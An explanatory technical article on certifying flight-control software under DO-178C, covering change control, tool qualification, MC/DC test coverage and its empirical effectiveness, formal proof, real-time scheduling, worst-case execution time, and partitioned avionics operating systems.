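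The authority's level of scrutiny varies by project. FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) deleted part of the chapter on reviews "to allow flexibility", and FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) calls for staff to supplement the instructions with good judgment. In the United States, designated engineering representatives do much of the examination. The FAA authorises these engineers to act for it, and they may be independent consultants or employees of the applicant. If the FAA decides not to take part in the liaison process, its circular on DO-178C allows the applicant to treat the liaison objectives as satisfied once the applicant has produced the required data. Employees of the company that makes a Level A program are therefore usually the people who check it most closely.

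### What a one-line change triggers

The evidence applies to one exact version of the software. Configuration management keeps the evidence matched to that version by labelling every version of every item and freezing approved sets of items as baselines. Changing an item in a baseline requires a formal request, usually a decision by a change control board, and a new version. The team must also control its compiler and other tools because a different compiler version may produce slightly different code from the same source, as Holloway and Graydon point out.

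Now suppose that further tests show the tail can bear only 9 degrees. A programmer could change 10 to 9 in one line. But first the team must carry out a change impact analysis, which FAA guidance describes as determining the extent of the modification, its effects and the verification it requires. The work might go like this:

1. An engineer files a problem report against the current version, and the change control board approves the work.
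2. The systems engineers revise their requirement, and the safety assessors check that 9 degrees still gives the pilot enough control.
3. The software team follows the trace links to everything that depends on the limit. It finds that the formula still leads to 10 degrees just below 300 knots, so the one-line change would bring back a small jump. The factor of 0.75 must become 0.8. The team also finds a separate monitor that disconnects the computer if a command exceeds 10 degrees, and which would now miss a command of 9.5.
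4. The engineers revise the requirements, code and tests for both programs, and repeat the affected reviews, with independence where the level requires it.
5. They rebuild the software with the recorded tools and run the affected tests again. At 290 knots, the expected limit is now 17 degrees instead of 17.5. They also check the timing, memory use and coverage of the new code.
6. Quality assurance staff check the records, the team creates a new baseline, and the applicant summarises the analysis for the authority.

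A good analysis also saves work by showing which evidence the change does not affect. It can do so only if the trace data are complete and the components have few effects on one another. An update to an operating system on the same computer starts the same process, and the applicant needs to know what its supplier changed.

### Why applicants verify a compiler's output and not the compiler

A faulty tool can put an error into a program or fail to find one. An applicant must qualify any tool that eliminates, reduces or automates work required by DO-178C, unless the applicant checks the tool's output in another way. DO-330 provides the objectives for qualification, and the tool qualification level (TQL) depends on the tool's use and the software level.

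| How the applicant uses the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It could miss an error, and the applicant also relies on it to reduce other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A compiler's output runs on the aircraft, so an applicant who wanted to rely on that output at Level A without checking it would have to qualify the compiler to TQL-1. That takes roughly as much work as developing Level A flight software. The whole compiler needs requirements, design, reviews and thorough tests, with more work whenever it changes. A compiler may be far larger than the program it compiles, and most of its features may be irrelevant to that program. The applicant has to test the executable anyway,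 and the executable is what the compiler produced. At Level A, engineers also verify any object code that they cannot trace to the source. Treating the compiler as untrusted and checking its output is therefore usually less work than qualifying it.

Qualifying a code generator, which turns control diagrams into source code, can be worth the effort because engineers can then skip some of the checks on every piece of code it writes. A language model that writes code would also need qualification unless people or other tools verified its output.

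Many verification tools need only TQL-5. For a tool that measures test coverage, the applicant defines what the tool must do, shows that it is installed correctly and tests that it works in the project's environment. Holloway and Graydon found that the evidence at TQL-5 concerns the tool's operation, configuration management and quality assurance, and that more detailed tool requirements begin at TQL-4.

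### What is known about the cost

There is little reliable public data on what Level A work costs. Rapita Systems puts writing the code at 5% or less of the total effort, but the company sells verification tools and gives no data for the estimate. In Umer's staffing figures, developers made up about a fifth of the company's team and also prepared much of the technical documentation. Both sources support the view that most of the money goes on establishing what the code should do and checking that it does so. Every additional requirement needs its own reviews, tests and trace links, so a manufacturer has good reason to keep both its program and the operating system small.

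The widest and oldest survey, by Hayhurst and colleagues, found that 47% of those able to estimate the cost of independence considered it substantial, while 43.5% called it small or negligible. Among people with Level A experience, about three quarters rated the cost of MC/DC as substantial or nearly prohibitive. These opinions about DO-178B were collected in 1999, before today's tools, and the researchers could not draw a random sample because nobody had a list of the people who did this work.

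Some of the cost came from disagreement over what the objectives required. Of 52 respondents who had worked with more than one FAA certification office, 39 had received inconsistent guidance on software, and 61% of those 39 reported major extra costs. A possible explanation, from Holloway and Graydon, is that DO-178C rarely gives reasons for its objectives, so two assessors can reasonably want different evidence for the same one. The committee that wrote the standard agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed but did not agree on why.

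Estimates of the total increase are even weaker. Hilderman (2014), in *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification*, wrote that DO-178B had raised software certification costs by 20 to 40%, and that DO-178C could add more. Hilderman is a certification consultant. Any such percentage also depends on the company, since one that already reviewed and tested its code carefully would have less to add.

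Umer compared two projects at the flight-control company, one run in the traditional sequence of phases and one in short cycles based on Scrum, a common method of organising software teams. The Scrum-based project took 76% less total effort per requirement, although its repeated cycles added verification work. Both projects aimed at Level A, so much of the usual effort may come from how companies organise the work rather than from DO-178C. But with only one project of each kind, differences in the software or the team's experience could explain much of the gap.

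## How thoroughly must Level A code be tested?

DO-178C does not require engineers to test every path through a program, even at Level A. Many people believe that it does, but nobody could meet such a requirement. A path is one complete route through the code, and each if-statement offers two ways forward. Two independent if-statements in sequence give four paths, three give eight, and twenty give

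2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

Twenty if-statements in a row can create about a million paths through a program. At 100 tests a second, a test bench would finish testing them in about three hours. Another twenty if-statements would raise the time to almost 350 years, and a flight-control program may have thousands. Even testing every path could still miss errors, because a calculation that gives the right answer at 290 knots may give a wrong one at 291.

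Engineers instead measure how much of the code their requirements-based tests exercised, and the measure is stricter for more critical software.

### Tests come from the requirements

Some tests exercise a single component, some exercise several together, and some run the program on its target computer. At Level D, the tests must cover the high-level requirements, and from Level C upwards they must also cover the low-level requirements.

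Every requirement needs tests with normal inputs and, where it makes sense, robustness tests. For robustness tests, testers may send bad sensor values, start the system in an abnormal state, force a loop past its intended limit, make a task overrun its time slot or attempt a forbidden change of mode.

Whether tests catch a mistake can depend on the input values chosen. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of a signal that must switch on when altitude exceeds 2,500 feet. Tests at 25 and 32,000 feet would pass even if the programmer had typed 5,200 instead of 2,500. Tests at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501 feet would catch that mistake, as well as the use of "at least 2,500" in place of "more than 2,500".

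Thorough requirements-based tests can still leave some code unexecuted, because the tester doesn't know how the programmer chose to meet the requirement. *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage* (Chilenski, 2001), a study for the FAA, uses the example of a program that takes three lengths and decides whether they form an equilateral, isosceles or scalene triangle, or no triangle. One programmer checks first whether the lengths can form a triangle and then works out the type. Another works out the type first and then makes a separate validity check for each type. A single test with impossible lengths exercises the first programmer's only validity check but just one of the second programmer's three.

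Programmers may also add behaviour that is not in the requirements, and tests written from those requirements are not designed to trigger it. Structural coverage analysis addresses both problems. Engineers record which parts of the code ran during the requirements-based tests and investigate any that did not.

### Statements, decisions and conditions

DO-178C uses three main measures of structural coverage. To compare them, suppose that a program controls the ground spoilers, the panels on top of the wings that rise after landing and help to put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. An invented requirement is to raise them if the pilot has armed them and either the left or the right wheels carry weight. In code, the test is

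A and (B or C),

where A means "armed", B "weight on the left wheels" and C "weight on the right wheels". Each of the three is a condition, a true-or-false item with no "and", "or" or "not" inside it. The whole expression is a decision. TTF below stands for a test in which A and B are true and C is false.

| Measure | Required at | What must happen during the tests | Smallest set for this decision |
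|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Levels A, B and C | Every statement runs | 1 test: TTF |
| Decision coverage | Levels A and B | Every decision comes out both true and false | 2 tests: TTF, FTF |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Level A | Each condition, by itself, changes the outcome of its decision | 4 tests: TTF, FTF, TFF, TFT |
| Multiple condition coverage | No level | Every combination of conditions occurs | 8 tests |

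Statement coverage is weak. The single test TTF achieves it by running the instruction that raises the spoilers, but TTF would also pass if the programmer had written "or" in place of "and". Decision coverage also requires a case in which the spoilers stay down, such as FTF. But both tests would pass if the program ignored the wheels and checked only whether the pilot had armed the spoilers.

MC/DC requires evidence that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For each condition, engineers look for two tests in which only that condition and the outcome differ.

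| Condition | Spoilers rise | Spoilers stay down |
|---|---|---|
| A, armed | TTF | FTF |
| B, left wheels | TTF | TFF |
| C, right wheels | TFT | TFF |

Three separate pairs would take six tests, but here TTF and TFF each belong to two pairs, so four are enough. Longer decisions can share tests in the same way. The first condition needs two tests, and each further condition needs only one more if it can be paired with a test already in the set. A decision with n different conditions therefore needs at least n + 1 tests, compared with 2ⁿ for every combination.

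Chilenski and Miller (1994), in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, presented MC/DC as a way to get much of the benefit of testing every combination of conditions without the exponential growth in tests. Hayhurst and colleagues use the example of a decision with 36 inputs. Testing every combination at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests. Decisions this long are rare. In five Level A systems from two aeroplane models, Chilenski found 20,256 logical expressions, of which two had at least 36 conditions. About 81% had only one condition, and for those MC/DC is the same as decision coverage.

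### Unique-cause and masking MC/DC

The pairs in the table follow the unique-cause form of MC/DC, in which only one condition may change between the two tests. This form breaks down when a condition appears twice. The spoiler decision could equally be written as

(A and B) or (A and C).

It means the same, but DO-178C counts each appearance of A as a separate condition, and a test cannot change one without changing the other.

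The masking form allows other conditions to change as long as those changes cannot affect the outcome. For example, TTF and FFT differ in all three conditions, but "B or C" is true in both, so only the change in A can have altered the result. In the original expression, A has three pairs under the unique-cause form and nine under the masking form. DO-178B's definition described only the unique-cause form, while DO-178C's also allows masking.

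In theory, masking can reduce the number of tests to about twice the square root of the number of conditions. A decision with 76 conditions would need 18 tests instead of 77. But on the expressions from the five Level A systems, Chilenski found that both forms needed about the same number of tests and were almost equally good at detecting errors. Chilenski recommended masking mainly because it gives testers more pairs to choose from, so tests written from requirements are more likely to include one.

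### What engineers do about code the tests missed

If some of the code did not run during testing, or the tests did not show that a condition can change a decision's outcome on its own, engineers must find out why. There are four usual explanations.

A gap in test coverage may mean that the testers missed a case that the requirements cover, in which case they add a test for it. The requirements may also be incomplete, for example because a programmer added a sensible check for a failed sensor without telling anyone. The team then writes the missing requirement, reviews it and tests against it. Chilenski, who worked at Boeing, reported that undocumented decisions like this were the most common cause of such gaps, and considered exposing them more important than finding individual errors.

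The third possibility is dead code, which is there by mistake, perhaps left over from an earlier version, and can never run in service. The team removes it. Deactivated code, such as an option for another model of aircraft, is there on purpose but does not run in this configuration. The applicant may keep it, with evidence that it cannot start by accident, and must test it for any configuration that does use it. An operating system can contain a lot of deactivated code because one aircraft may use only a few of its functions. This is one reason coverage of the Linux kernel is hard to measure.

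Any test added to fill a gap in coverage must come from a requirement, and so must its expected result. Testers may not simply read the code and invent inputs that make it run, because they would tend to take the program's actual output as correct, and a wrong program would pass. They would also miss any requirement the programmer forgot to implement, since no code for it exists.

Components can each have full MC/DC and still fail to work together. In the elevator example, the component that reads the airspeed and the one that calculates the limit could each pass all their tests but run in the wrong order. From Level C upwards, engineers must therefore also show that their tests exercised the data coupling and control coupling between components. Data coupling means that one component depends on data that another can change, and control coupling means that one influences whether or when another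 runs.

Engineers normally measure coverage on the source code, but a compiler may add instructions that the programmer didn't write, such as a check that an array index is in range. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests that run every source statement in a logic-heavy program might run 75% or less of the compiled instructions. Level A therefore requires the extra check on compiled code that does not trace to the source. Engineers do not have to repeat MC/DC on the whole compiled program, though people often assume they do.

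An applicant may measure coverage on the compiled code instead of the source code, but only with an analysis showing that the two are equivalent. Taking every branch in the compiled code both ways does not always satisfy MC/DC. For the expression "(A and B) or C", a compiler typically produces three branches, one for each condition, and skips any condition that can no longer affect the answer. Three tests can take every branch both ways, but MC/DC needs four.

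### Does MC/DC find mistakes?

The case for MC/DC over the weaker measures is partly a matter of counting. Chilenski assumed that a programmer had replaced the correct decision with some other function of the same conditions, chosen at random. With three conditions there are eight combinations of inputs, and so 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. Each test reveals the function's answer for one combination and rules out half of the functions that remain. After M tests, the chance of having caught the error is about

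1 − 1/2ᴹ.

That gives roughly 50% for the one test that statement coverage needs, 75% for the two that decision coverage needs, and 94% for the four that MC/DC needs.

Programmers' errors are not random, so Chilenski also made small changes to correct expressions and checked whether tests that satisfied MC/DC would detect them. For expressions with two to five conditions, the tests detected between 91% and 95% of the altered versions. But the formula depends only on the number of tests, so it would give the same result for any four different tests. Chilenski could not say whether MC/DC was better than an equal number of random tests.

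Whether tests that satisfy MC/DC reveal an error depends partly on the kind of error. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* examines three kinds. The tests usually reveal a wrong operator, such as "or" in place of "and". They also catch most cases in which the programmer has used the wrong condition. For "A and B" miscoded as "A and C", there are eight minimal sets of tests. Six produce a wrong output, and a seventh leaves a gap in coverage that should lead engineers to the error. The eighth misses it because B and C happen to have the same value in every test.

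Misplaced brackets are harder to catch. If the programmer writes the spoiler decision as "(A and B) or C", a faulty signal from the right wheels could raise the spoilers in flight even when the pilot has not armed them. The four tests TTF, FTF, TFF and TFT satisfy MC/DC for both the correct and incorrect versions, but they miss the mistake because both versions produce the same results. Using FFT instead of FTF to check the arming condition would still satisfy MC/DC and would expose the mistake. An obvious test from the requirement, in which both sets of wheels carry weight but the pilot has not armed the spoilers, would also expose it.

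MC/DC also does little to check arithmetic. The elevator limit between 280 and 300 knots is a formula with no decision in it, so a single test achieves full coverage. If that test is run at exactly 280 knots, it gives 25 degrees whether the factor is 0.75 or 0.8, so it would not detect that the wrong one had been used. Most of a neural network's calculation is arithmetic, so full coverage of its code would reveal little about how it behaves.

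### The HETE-2 satellite

Companies rarely publish their test results, so there is little evidence from real projects. An exception is *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000), which reports tests of the attitude-control software for HETE-2, a scientific satellite. The program was about 6,000 lines of C and used magnetic coils and a spinning wheel to point the spacecraft. A failure could have ended the mission.

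Dupuy and Leveson first wrote tests from the specification. These tests exposed several errors, including a threshold that was a thousand times too large. They then measured coverage and added tests until the set satisfied MC/DC. Much of the code that had not run handled error conditions that simulated flights had never produced, such as a failed magnetometer, an impossible voltage or a clock that jumped backwards.

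Most of the new tests passed, but some revealed faults:

- The program stored the state of the four solar paddles as four bits, but some of the code still expected the single bit of an earlier version. As a result, it used the wrong figures for the satellite's mass distribution after the paddles opened. The effect was too small to notice in the first round of tests.
- If one sun sensor reported an error, the program discarded the data from all of them. That was reasonable for a brief interruption but not for a sensor that had failed permanently.
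- An incorrect magnetometer selection made the program use a memory address that nobody had set, and it crashed.

The analysis also led them to remove a function that was meant to limit the coil commands but never ran, because another function already did this.

This is good evidence for measuring structural coverage, but weaker evidence for choosing MC/DC over decision coverage. Dupuy and Leveson identified one problem that only MC/DC had exposed, and it would have caused no damage. Decision coverage would also have led them to the more important paddle error, though they argued that this was luck, because the code happened to use an "or" rather than an "and". Only 11% of the program's decisions had more than one condition, so MC/DC had few chances to find additional errors and took little more effort than decision coverage. Measuring coverage and writing the extra tests took about 40% of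 all testing time.

### Why the same program can be easier or harder to cover

Programmers can make MC/DC easier to satisfy by splitting a long decision into short ones. The spoiler code could first calculate

wheels = B or C

and then

raise = A and wheels.

The program behaves exactly as before, but MC/DC now applies to each line separately. Suppose the requirement was to wait for weight on both the left and the right wheels, and the programmer wrote "or" by mistake. The tests FTF, FFT, TFF and TTT satisfy MC/DC for both lines, and the spoilers behave as required in all four. In FTF and TFF, the first line gives the wrong answer, but the pilot has not armed the spoilers, so the error never reaches the output. If the decision were on one line, MC/DC would require TFT. In that test, the spoilers would rise with weight on the left wheels only, and the tester would see the mistake.

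This example is adapted from *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (Gay, Rajan and colleagues, 2016), which studied four systems from the avionics maker Rockwell Collins. The researchers produced two equivalent versions of each system, one with short, split decisions and one with long, combined ones. They used a tool to generate tests to satisfy MC/DC for each version, then counted how many deliberately inserted faults the tests detected at the program's outputs. The table gives median results.

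| System | Tests, split version | Tests, combined version | Faults found, split version | Faults found, combined version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display manager, first part | 27 | 450 | 1.5% | 67.8% |
| Display manager, second part | 69 | 250 | 85.0% | 88.8% |
| Vertical flight guidance | 68 | 334 | 51.2% | 85.6% |
| Lateral flight guidance | 28 | 63 | 61.0% | 74.9% |

The tests for the split versions achieved only 13% to 68% of the possible MC/DC on the combined versions. A company that reports 100% MC/DC may therefore have done far less testing than another that reports the same figure for an equivalent program. Splitting a decision also makes code easier to read, so programmers may weaken the measure without meaning to.

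The difference came largely from which variables the testers could observe. When the researchers checked every internal variable as well as the outputs, the tests for the split versions found slightly more faults than those for the combined ones. They considered this level of checking impractical for most projects, and recommended measuring MC/DC on the combined version, whatever form the code that flies takes.

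### Coverage as a measure and as a target

Tools can now automatically generate tests that satisfy MC/DC, which would remove much of the labour. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues compared such tests with random ones of equal total length, using the same four Rockwell Collins systems, plus a NASA model of a space shuttle docking and two parts of a medical infusion pump.

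On all four avionics systems, the random tests revealed more of the inserted faults at the outputs than the tests generated to satisfy MC/DC. They found 93% against 80% for lateral flight guidance, and 36% against 19% for the first part of the display manager. The generated tests were often only one or two steps long, which gave an error little time to reach an output. The generated tests did better on the other three systems, because random inputs seldom reached the interesting states. In the docking model, generated tests found 23% of the faults and random tests 2%. Neither approach did well there, so a high coverage figure alone is poor evidence that the tests are good.

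Supporters of MC/DC can reply that coverage is meant to measure tests, not generate them. DO-178C requires engineers to write tests from requirements, whereas the generated tests in these experiments came from the code's structure. Gay and colleagues found some support for this reply when they started with random tests and used MC/DC to decide which to keep. The resulting sets found up to 7% more faults on the avionics systems than random sets of the same size. This modest gain was mostly absent where random tests could not achieve high coverage.

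The reply describes the rules correctly, but it depends on people following them. Once an authority requires a coverage figure, a team that is short of time has a reason to aim for the figure. An auditor can guard against this by picking a test and asking which requirement it came from and how the tester worked out the expected result. Another remedy is observable MC/DC, a stricter measure that DO-178C does not require. Under it, the effect of each condition must reach something the test checks. On all seven systems, tests generated for this measure found more inserted faults at the outputs than random tests did. They did worse than random tests on one part of the infusion pump with real faults.

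### Where proof can replace tests

A test checks one sequence of inputs, whereas a mathematical proof can cover all of them. DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, allows applicants to use proofs in place of some tests as well as some reviews. Take the original elevator formula, with its factor of 0.75. For any airspeed v from 280 to 300 knots,

0 ≤ 0.75 × (v − 280) ≤ 15,

so the limit, which is 25 minus this amount, always lies between 10 and 25 degrees. No number of tests at individual speeds could establish that for every speed in the range. A proof tool applies the same kind of reasoning to the program itself, and must also allow for the way a computer rounds numbers.

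DO-333 requires the proof method to be sound, which means that it never reports a property as proved when the property could be false. The applicant must justify every assumption, such as the range of speeds that the sensor can report, and may need to qualify the tool. MC/DC cannot measure a proof, because a proof does not run the code. If proof replaces the tests that would have provided coverage, the applicant must instead show that the proofs cover each requirement fully and that the requirements describe the program's behaviour for all inputs. The applicant must also look for dead code and for outputs that depend on inputs they should not.

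Airbus was using proof in this way before DO-333 existed. For some critical software on the A380, its engineers replaced tests of individual functions with what they called unit proof. They wrote each function's low-level requirement as a logical statement of what must be true before the function runs and what must be true afterwards. Caveat, a tool developed by the French atomic energy commission, then helped them prove that the C code met the requirement. Separately, in 2003, a tool called Astrée analysed the A340's primary flight-control software, about 132,000 lines of C. It proved that the program was free of run-time errors such as dividing by zero or exceeding the bounds of an array.

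Unit proof suits small functions with precise requirements, and it works best where a tool can do most of the reasoning automatically. A proof about source code assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly and that the processor executes it as expected, so DO-333 still requires tests of the finished program on the target computer.

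## What must an operating system do in a flight-control computer?

An operating system for flight control must run each program on time and keep programs on the same computer from interfering with each other. *Study of Commercial Off-The-Shelf (COTS) Real-Time Operating Systems* (Halwan and Krodel, 2002), a report to the FAA, explains that a result in a real-time system is correct only if it has the right value and arrives within its time limit.

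### Why a late command is a wrong one

Suppose that an aeroplane's nose swings up and down once a second, and the flight-control computer damps the swing by moving the elevator against it. The elevator should push hardest when the nose is moving fastest. If each command takes effect τ seconds late, it opposes the motion of τ seconds ago. For a swing that repeats f times a second, the damping is

cos(360° × f × τ)

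times what it would be without the delay. A delay of 15 milliseconds costs less than 1% of the damping. At 250 milliseconds there is no damping left, and at half a second the sign has reversed, so every command makes the swing bigger.

The faster the motion, the less time the flight-control system has to respond. An airframe bends in flight, and Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris report in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that the A340-600's flight-control system also controls this structural motion. If the structure flexed five times a second, a delay of 50 milliseconds would remove all the damping and 100 milliseconds would reverse it. Designers can allow for a constant delay in the control law, but an unpredictable delay is much harder to handle.

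Avionics engineers call such systems "hard real time". *Safety Considerations for WCET Evaluation Methods in Avionic Equipment* (Jean, Girbal et al., 2015) treats a single missed deadline at system level as a failure condition that may be catastrophic. An airliner would probably survive one command that came a few milliseconds late, but if the operating system has no upper limit on its delays, nobody can show that the delay will be that short or that the next command will be on time.

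### Scheduling by priority

A flight-control program consists of several tasks, which are pieces of work that the operating system can start and stop separately. A processor core runs one task at a time. Under fixed-priority scheduling, engineers assign each task a priority in advance, and the operating system always runs the ready task with the highest priority, interrupting a lower-priority task if necessary.

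A common rule, rate-monotonic scheduling, gives the highest priority to the task that runs most often. Engineers can then calculate whether every task will finish in time. Here is an invented example in which each task must finish before its next start:

| Task | Starts every | Longest running time | Priority | Latest finish after starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control law | 10 ms | 3 ms | High | 3 ms |
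| Air data | 20 ms | 5 ms | Middle | 8 ms |
| Logging | 40 ms | 9 ms | Low | 20 ms |

The worst moment for the logging task is when all three become ready together. The control law runs for 3 milliseconds and the air-data task for 5. Logging gets 2 milliseconds before the control law starts again at 10, and it does its remaining 7 between 13 and 20. In general, its finishing time R is the smallest value that satisfies

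R = 9 + 3 × ⌈R/10⌉ + 5 × ⌈R/20⌉,

where the brackets mean "round up". All three tasks meet their deadlines, so the schedule works, provided that the running times really are the longest possible and the tasks do not hold each other up.

Tasks that share data can delay each other. Suppose the logging task locks the airspeed record for the 1 millisecond it needs to copy it, so that no other task changes the record halfway through. At that moment the control law and the air-data task both become ready. The control law needs the record and must wait for logging to release it. But the air-data task has a higher priority than logging, so it runs first, for 5 milliseconds, and only then can logging finish its copy. The control law has now waited 6 milliseconds, most of them for a task that does not use the record, and finishes after 9. With one more middle-priority task of 4 milliseconds, it would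 finish after 13 and miss its deadline.

This is called priority inversion. The usual solution is priority inheritance, in which the operating system raises the logging task to the control law's priority while the control law is waiting. The logging task then releases the record after 1 millisecond, and the control law finishes after 4. Priority inheritance doesn't prevent deadlock, in which two tasks each hold something the other needs and both wait forever. Developers have to prevent that in other ways, such as making every task take its locks in the same order.

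### Interrupts and memory

An interrupt is a signal from a clock or device that makes the processor pause its current work and run a short piece of code called a handler. The kernel, the core of the operating system, sometimes has to block interrupts while it updates its own records, because a handler that ran during the update might use a partly changed record. Urgent signals have to wait until the kernel unblocks interrupts. For flight control, the longest such wait anywhere in the kernel and its device drivers matters, rather than the average. If one rarely used driver blocks interrupts for 20 milliseconds, an urgent signal could wait that long even if the average wait is 5 microseconds.

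Too many interrupts are also dangerous. If a faulty sensor sends 50,000 a second and each takes 20 microseconds to handle, they use up all of the processor's time. Halwan and Krodel suggest limiting how much time each program may use, and counting the time spent on its interrupts and kernel calls toward that limit.

Memory needs similar limits. Desktop programs repeatedly request and release memory, which leaves the free space scattered in pieces. A request for 40 kilobytes can fail on a computer with 100 kilobytes free because the largest piece is only 30. The time to find a large enough piece also varies, which makes timing analysis unreliable. A flight program therefore normally gets all its memory at start-up and keeps it. Krodel (2004) concluded in *Commercial Off-The-Shelf Real-Time Operating System and Architectural Considerations* that a shared avionics computer needs fixed locations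 for code, a maximum size for each task's stack (its working area), and a fixed size and location for any memory that programs allocate as they run.

### How long can a task take?

All of these calculations depend on the worst-case execution time. Engineers can calculate an upper limit for it, but they can't find it by timing test runs because the code has too many paths and starting conditions to try them all. The limit must never be below the true value, but it must also be close to it, because the schedule reserves that much time whether or not the task uses it.

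Airbus used to calculate a program's worst-case execution time by measuring small blocks of code under the worst starting conditions its engineers could find and adding up the results. Souyris, Le Pavec and colleagues, in *Computing the Worst Case Execution Time of an Avionics Program*, describe two safety-critical programs for which this method had worked well. In the simpler one, a tool had generated the code from diagrams, nearly all the branches and loops were inside the blocks, and each block ran exactly once per cycle.

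The method stopped working when the programs moved to a more modern processor, a PowerPC. Such processors have a cache, a small fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. If reading a number takes 1 clock cycle from the cache and 40 from main memory (invented figures), a thousand reads take between 1,000 and 40,000 cycles, depending on what ran before. Pipelines, which overlap the execution of several instructions, and branch prediction have similar effects. *An abstract interpretation-based timing validation of hard real-time avionics software* (Langenbach, Heckmann and colleagues, 2004) notes that the duration of a single instruction may also depend on the execution history. Adding up the worst case for every block therefore gave Airbus figures too high to be useful.

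Its engineers turned to a tool called aiT, which analyses the finished executable without running it. The tool

1. reconstructs the possible routes through the code
2. works out what range of values each variable can have, and from that how often each loop can repeat
3. identifies the memory reads that are certain to find their data in the cache
4. models how the instructions pass through the processor
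5. calculates the longest route.

Engineers have to supply facts that the tool can't work out, such as the size of the program's sine lookup table.

The calculated limits were typically about 25% above the longest measured times for the simpler program and about 50% above them for the second. The true worst case lies between the measured and calculated times. The second program needed a separate analysis for each of 256 tables of settings. Each analysis took an average of 12 hours, so all of them would have taken about four months on a single computer, but Airbus spread the work over many machines.

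These limits are only as accurate as the tool's model of the processor. Souyris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can formally prove the tool correct, so confidence in it has to come from validation. This is a reason to keep the program and the hardware simple. *WCET Computation of Safety-Critical Avionics Programs* (Souyris, 2010) reports that Airbus has always designed its flight-control software and computers to be as deterministic as possible. Airbus can be less strict with other avionics programs, for which a rare delay matters much less.

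### How an operating system can endanger the aircraft

Halwan and Krodel list 30 ways in which an off-the-shelf real-time operating system can go wrong, in seven groups. The table gives an example from each group, and the last column illustrates what might happen to a flight-control program.

| Group | Concerns listed | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data consistency | 4 | The system stores an input incorrectly | The control law uses the wrong airspeed |
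| Unused code | 2 | A function that no program calls starts by accident | Unknown, since nobody tested it in this use |
| Tasks | 3 | A task outgrows its stack | It overwrites another task's data |
| Scheduling | 6 | A call to the kernel has no time limit | The command is late |
| Memory and devices | 7 | A program gains access to a device it should not use | An actuator receives a stray command |
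| Queues | 3 | Messages arrive faster than a program reads them | The pilot's latest input is lost |
| Interrupts and errors | 5 | No code exists to handle an error | The computer stops |

Some remedies add features, such as a default handler that suspends a faulty task and saves its state. Others remove features that desktop programmers expect. If a control task is meant to run forever, the developers should remove the call that deletes tasks. Programs should not be free to create new tasks, because these could use up the processor time on which the schedule depends. Tasks should change priority only in special cases, such as priority inheritance.

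The list comes from a published paper and a review of typical products, so it covers what could go wrong but not how often it does. Halwan and Krodel warn that it is incomplete and is not a checklist, because two operating systems may provide the same feature in very different ways. They cite some evidence that the concerns are more than theoretical. A tool called Ballista fed combinations of valid and invalid values to 15 versions of operating systems that follow POSIX, a standard set of system calls. Many versions handled the invalid values poorly, and some crashed completely. None of these tests was on a certified flight computer.

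### From one computer per function to shared computers

Aircraft traditionally had a separate computer for each function, an arrangement called a federated architecture. The computers exchanged data over cables but shared neither memory nor processor time, so a fault in the cabin-pressure software couldn't easily reach the autopilot. The drawback was the large number of different boxes to build, certify, power, cool and maintain.

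Integrated modular avionics replaces many separate avionics computers with a few general-purpose ones, each running several programs. Programs that share a computer can overwrite each other's memory or take each other's processor time. Under DO-178C, an applicant can address this by developing every program on the computer to the level of the most critical one, but then a maintenance log that shares a computer with flight control would have to meet Level A. The alternative is partitioning, which confines each program to its own share of memory and processor time.

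The software that enforces the partitions must meet the level of the most critical program it protects. If that software failed, the maintenance program could disrupt flight control as badly as a fault in flight control itself could. Sometimes the level must be even higher. *Real-Time Operating Systems and Component Integration Considerations in Integrated Modular Avionics Systems* (Krodel and Romanski, 2007), another FAA study, gives the example of air traffic communications and flight management. The crew can use either one to keep track of the situation if the other fails, but if both run on one computer, they may fail together, with worse consequences than either failure alone.

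Memory partitioning usually depends on a memory management unit, a part of the processor that checks each access to memory. The kernel gives it a table of the addresses that the current program may read or write, and only the kernel may change that table. If the program attempts a forbidden access, the processor stops it and returns control to the kernel. Extra instructions in the program can provide the same protection by checking each address, but they take time to run and must be analyzed again for every project.

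The programs still have to exchange data. For example, the display needs to know where the elevators are. In one common method, the kernel copies each message from the sender's memory to the receiver's, so neither program can access the other's memory. Every wait for a message must have a time limit, or a failure of the sender would stop the receiver too.

Krodel and Romanski recommend that engineers evaluate a kernel by assuming that one partition contains code written deliberately to break out of it. The engineers should then show that this code could not get more memory or time than it was allocated, change the records that define the allocations, or disable the monitoring. An ordinary programming mistake is unlikely to do anything worse.

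Partitioning can also save work when software changes. If a change is confined to one partition and does not affect the memory or timing of the others, much of the evidence for the others remains valid.

### A 40-millisecond schedule

ARINC 653, a specification first published in 1997, defines how avionics programs and a partitioning operating system work together. The company that integrates the system writes a table listing when each partition runs. The operating system follows the table exactly and repeats it continuously. Each pass is called a major frame. A partition can schedule its own tasks by priority during its time slots.

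In this invented example, the frame lasts 40 milliseconds and flight control runs at the start of every 10.

| Time within the frame | Partition |
|---|---|
| 0–5 ms | Flight control |
| 5–10 ms | Displays |
| 10–15 ms | Flight control |
| 15–20 ms | Maintenance |
| 20–25 ms | Flight control |
| 25–30 ms | Displays |
| 30–35 ms | Flight control |
| 35–40 ms | Spare |

Flight control has half of the processor's time, displays a quarter, and maintenance an eighth. The remaining eighth is free for later additions. Suppose the slowest measured run of the flight-control program took 3.6 milliseconds and the calculated limit is 25% higher, or 4.5 milliseconds. That leaves half a millisecond of each 5-millisecond slot for switching between partitions.

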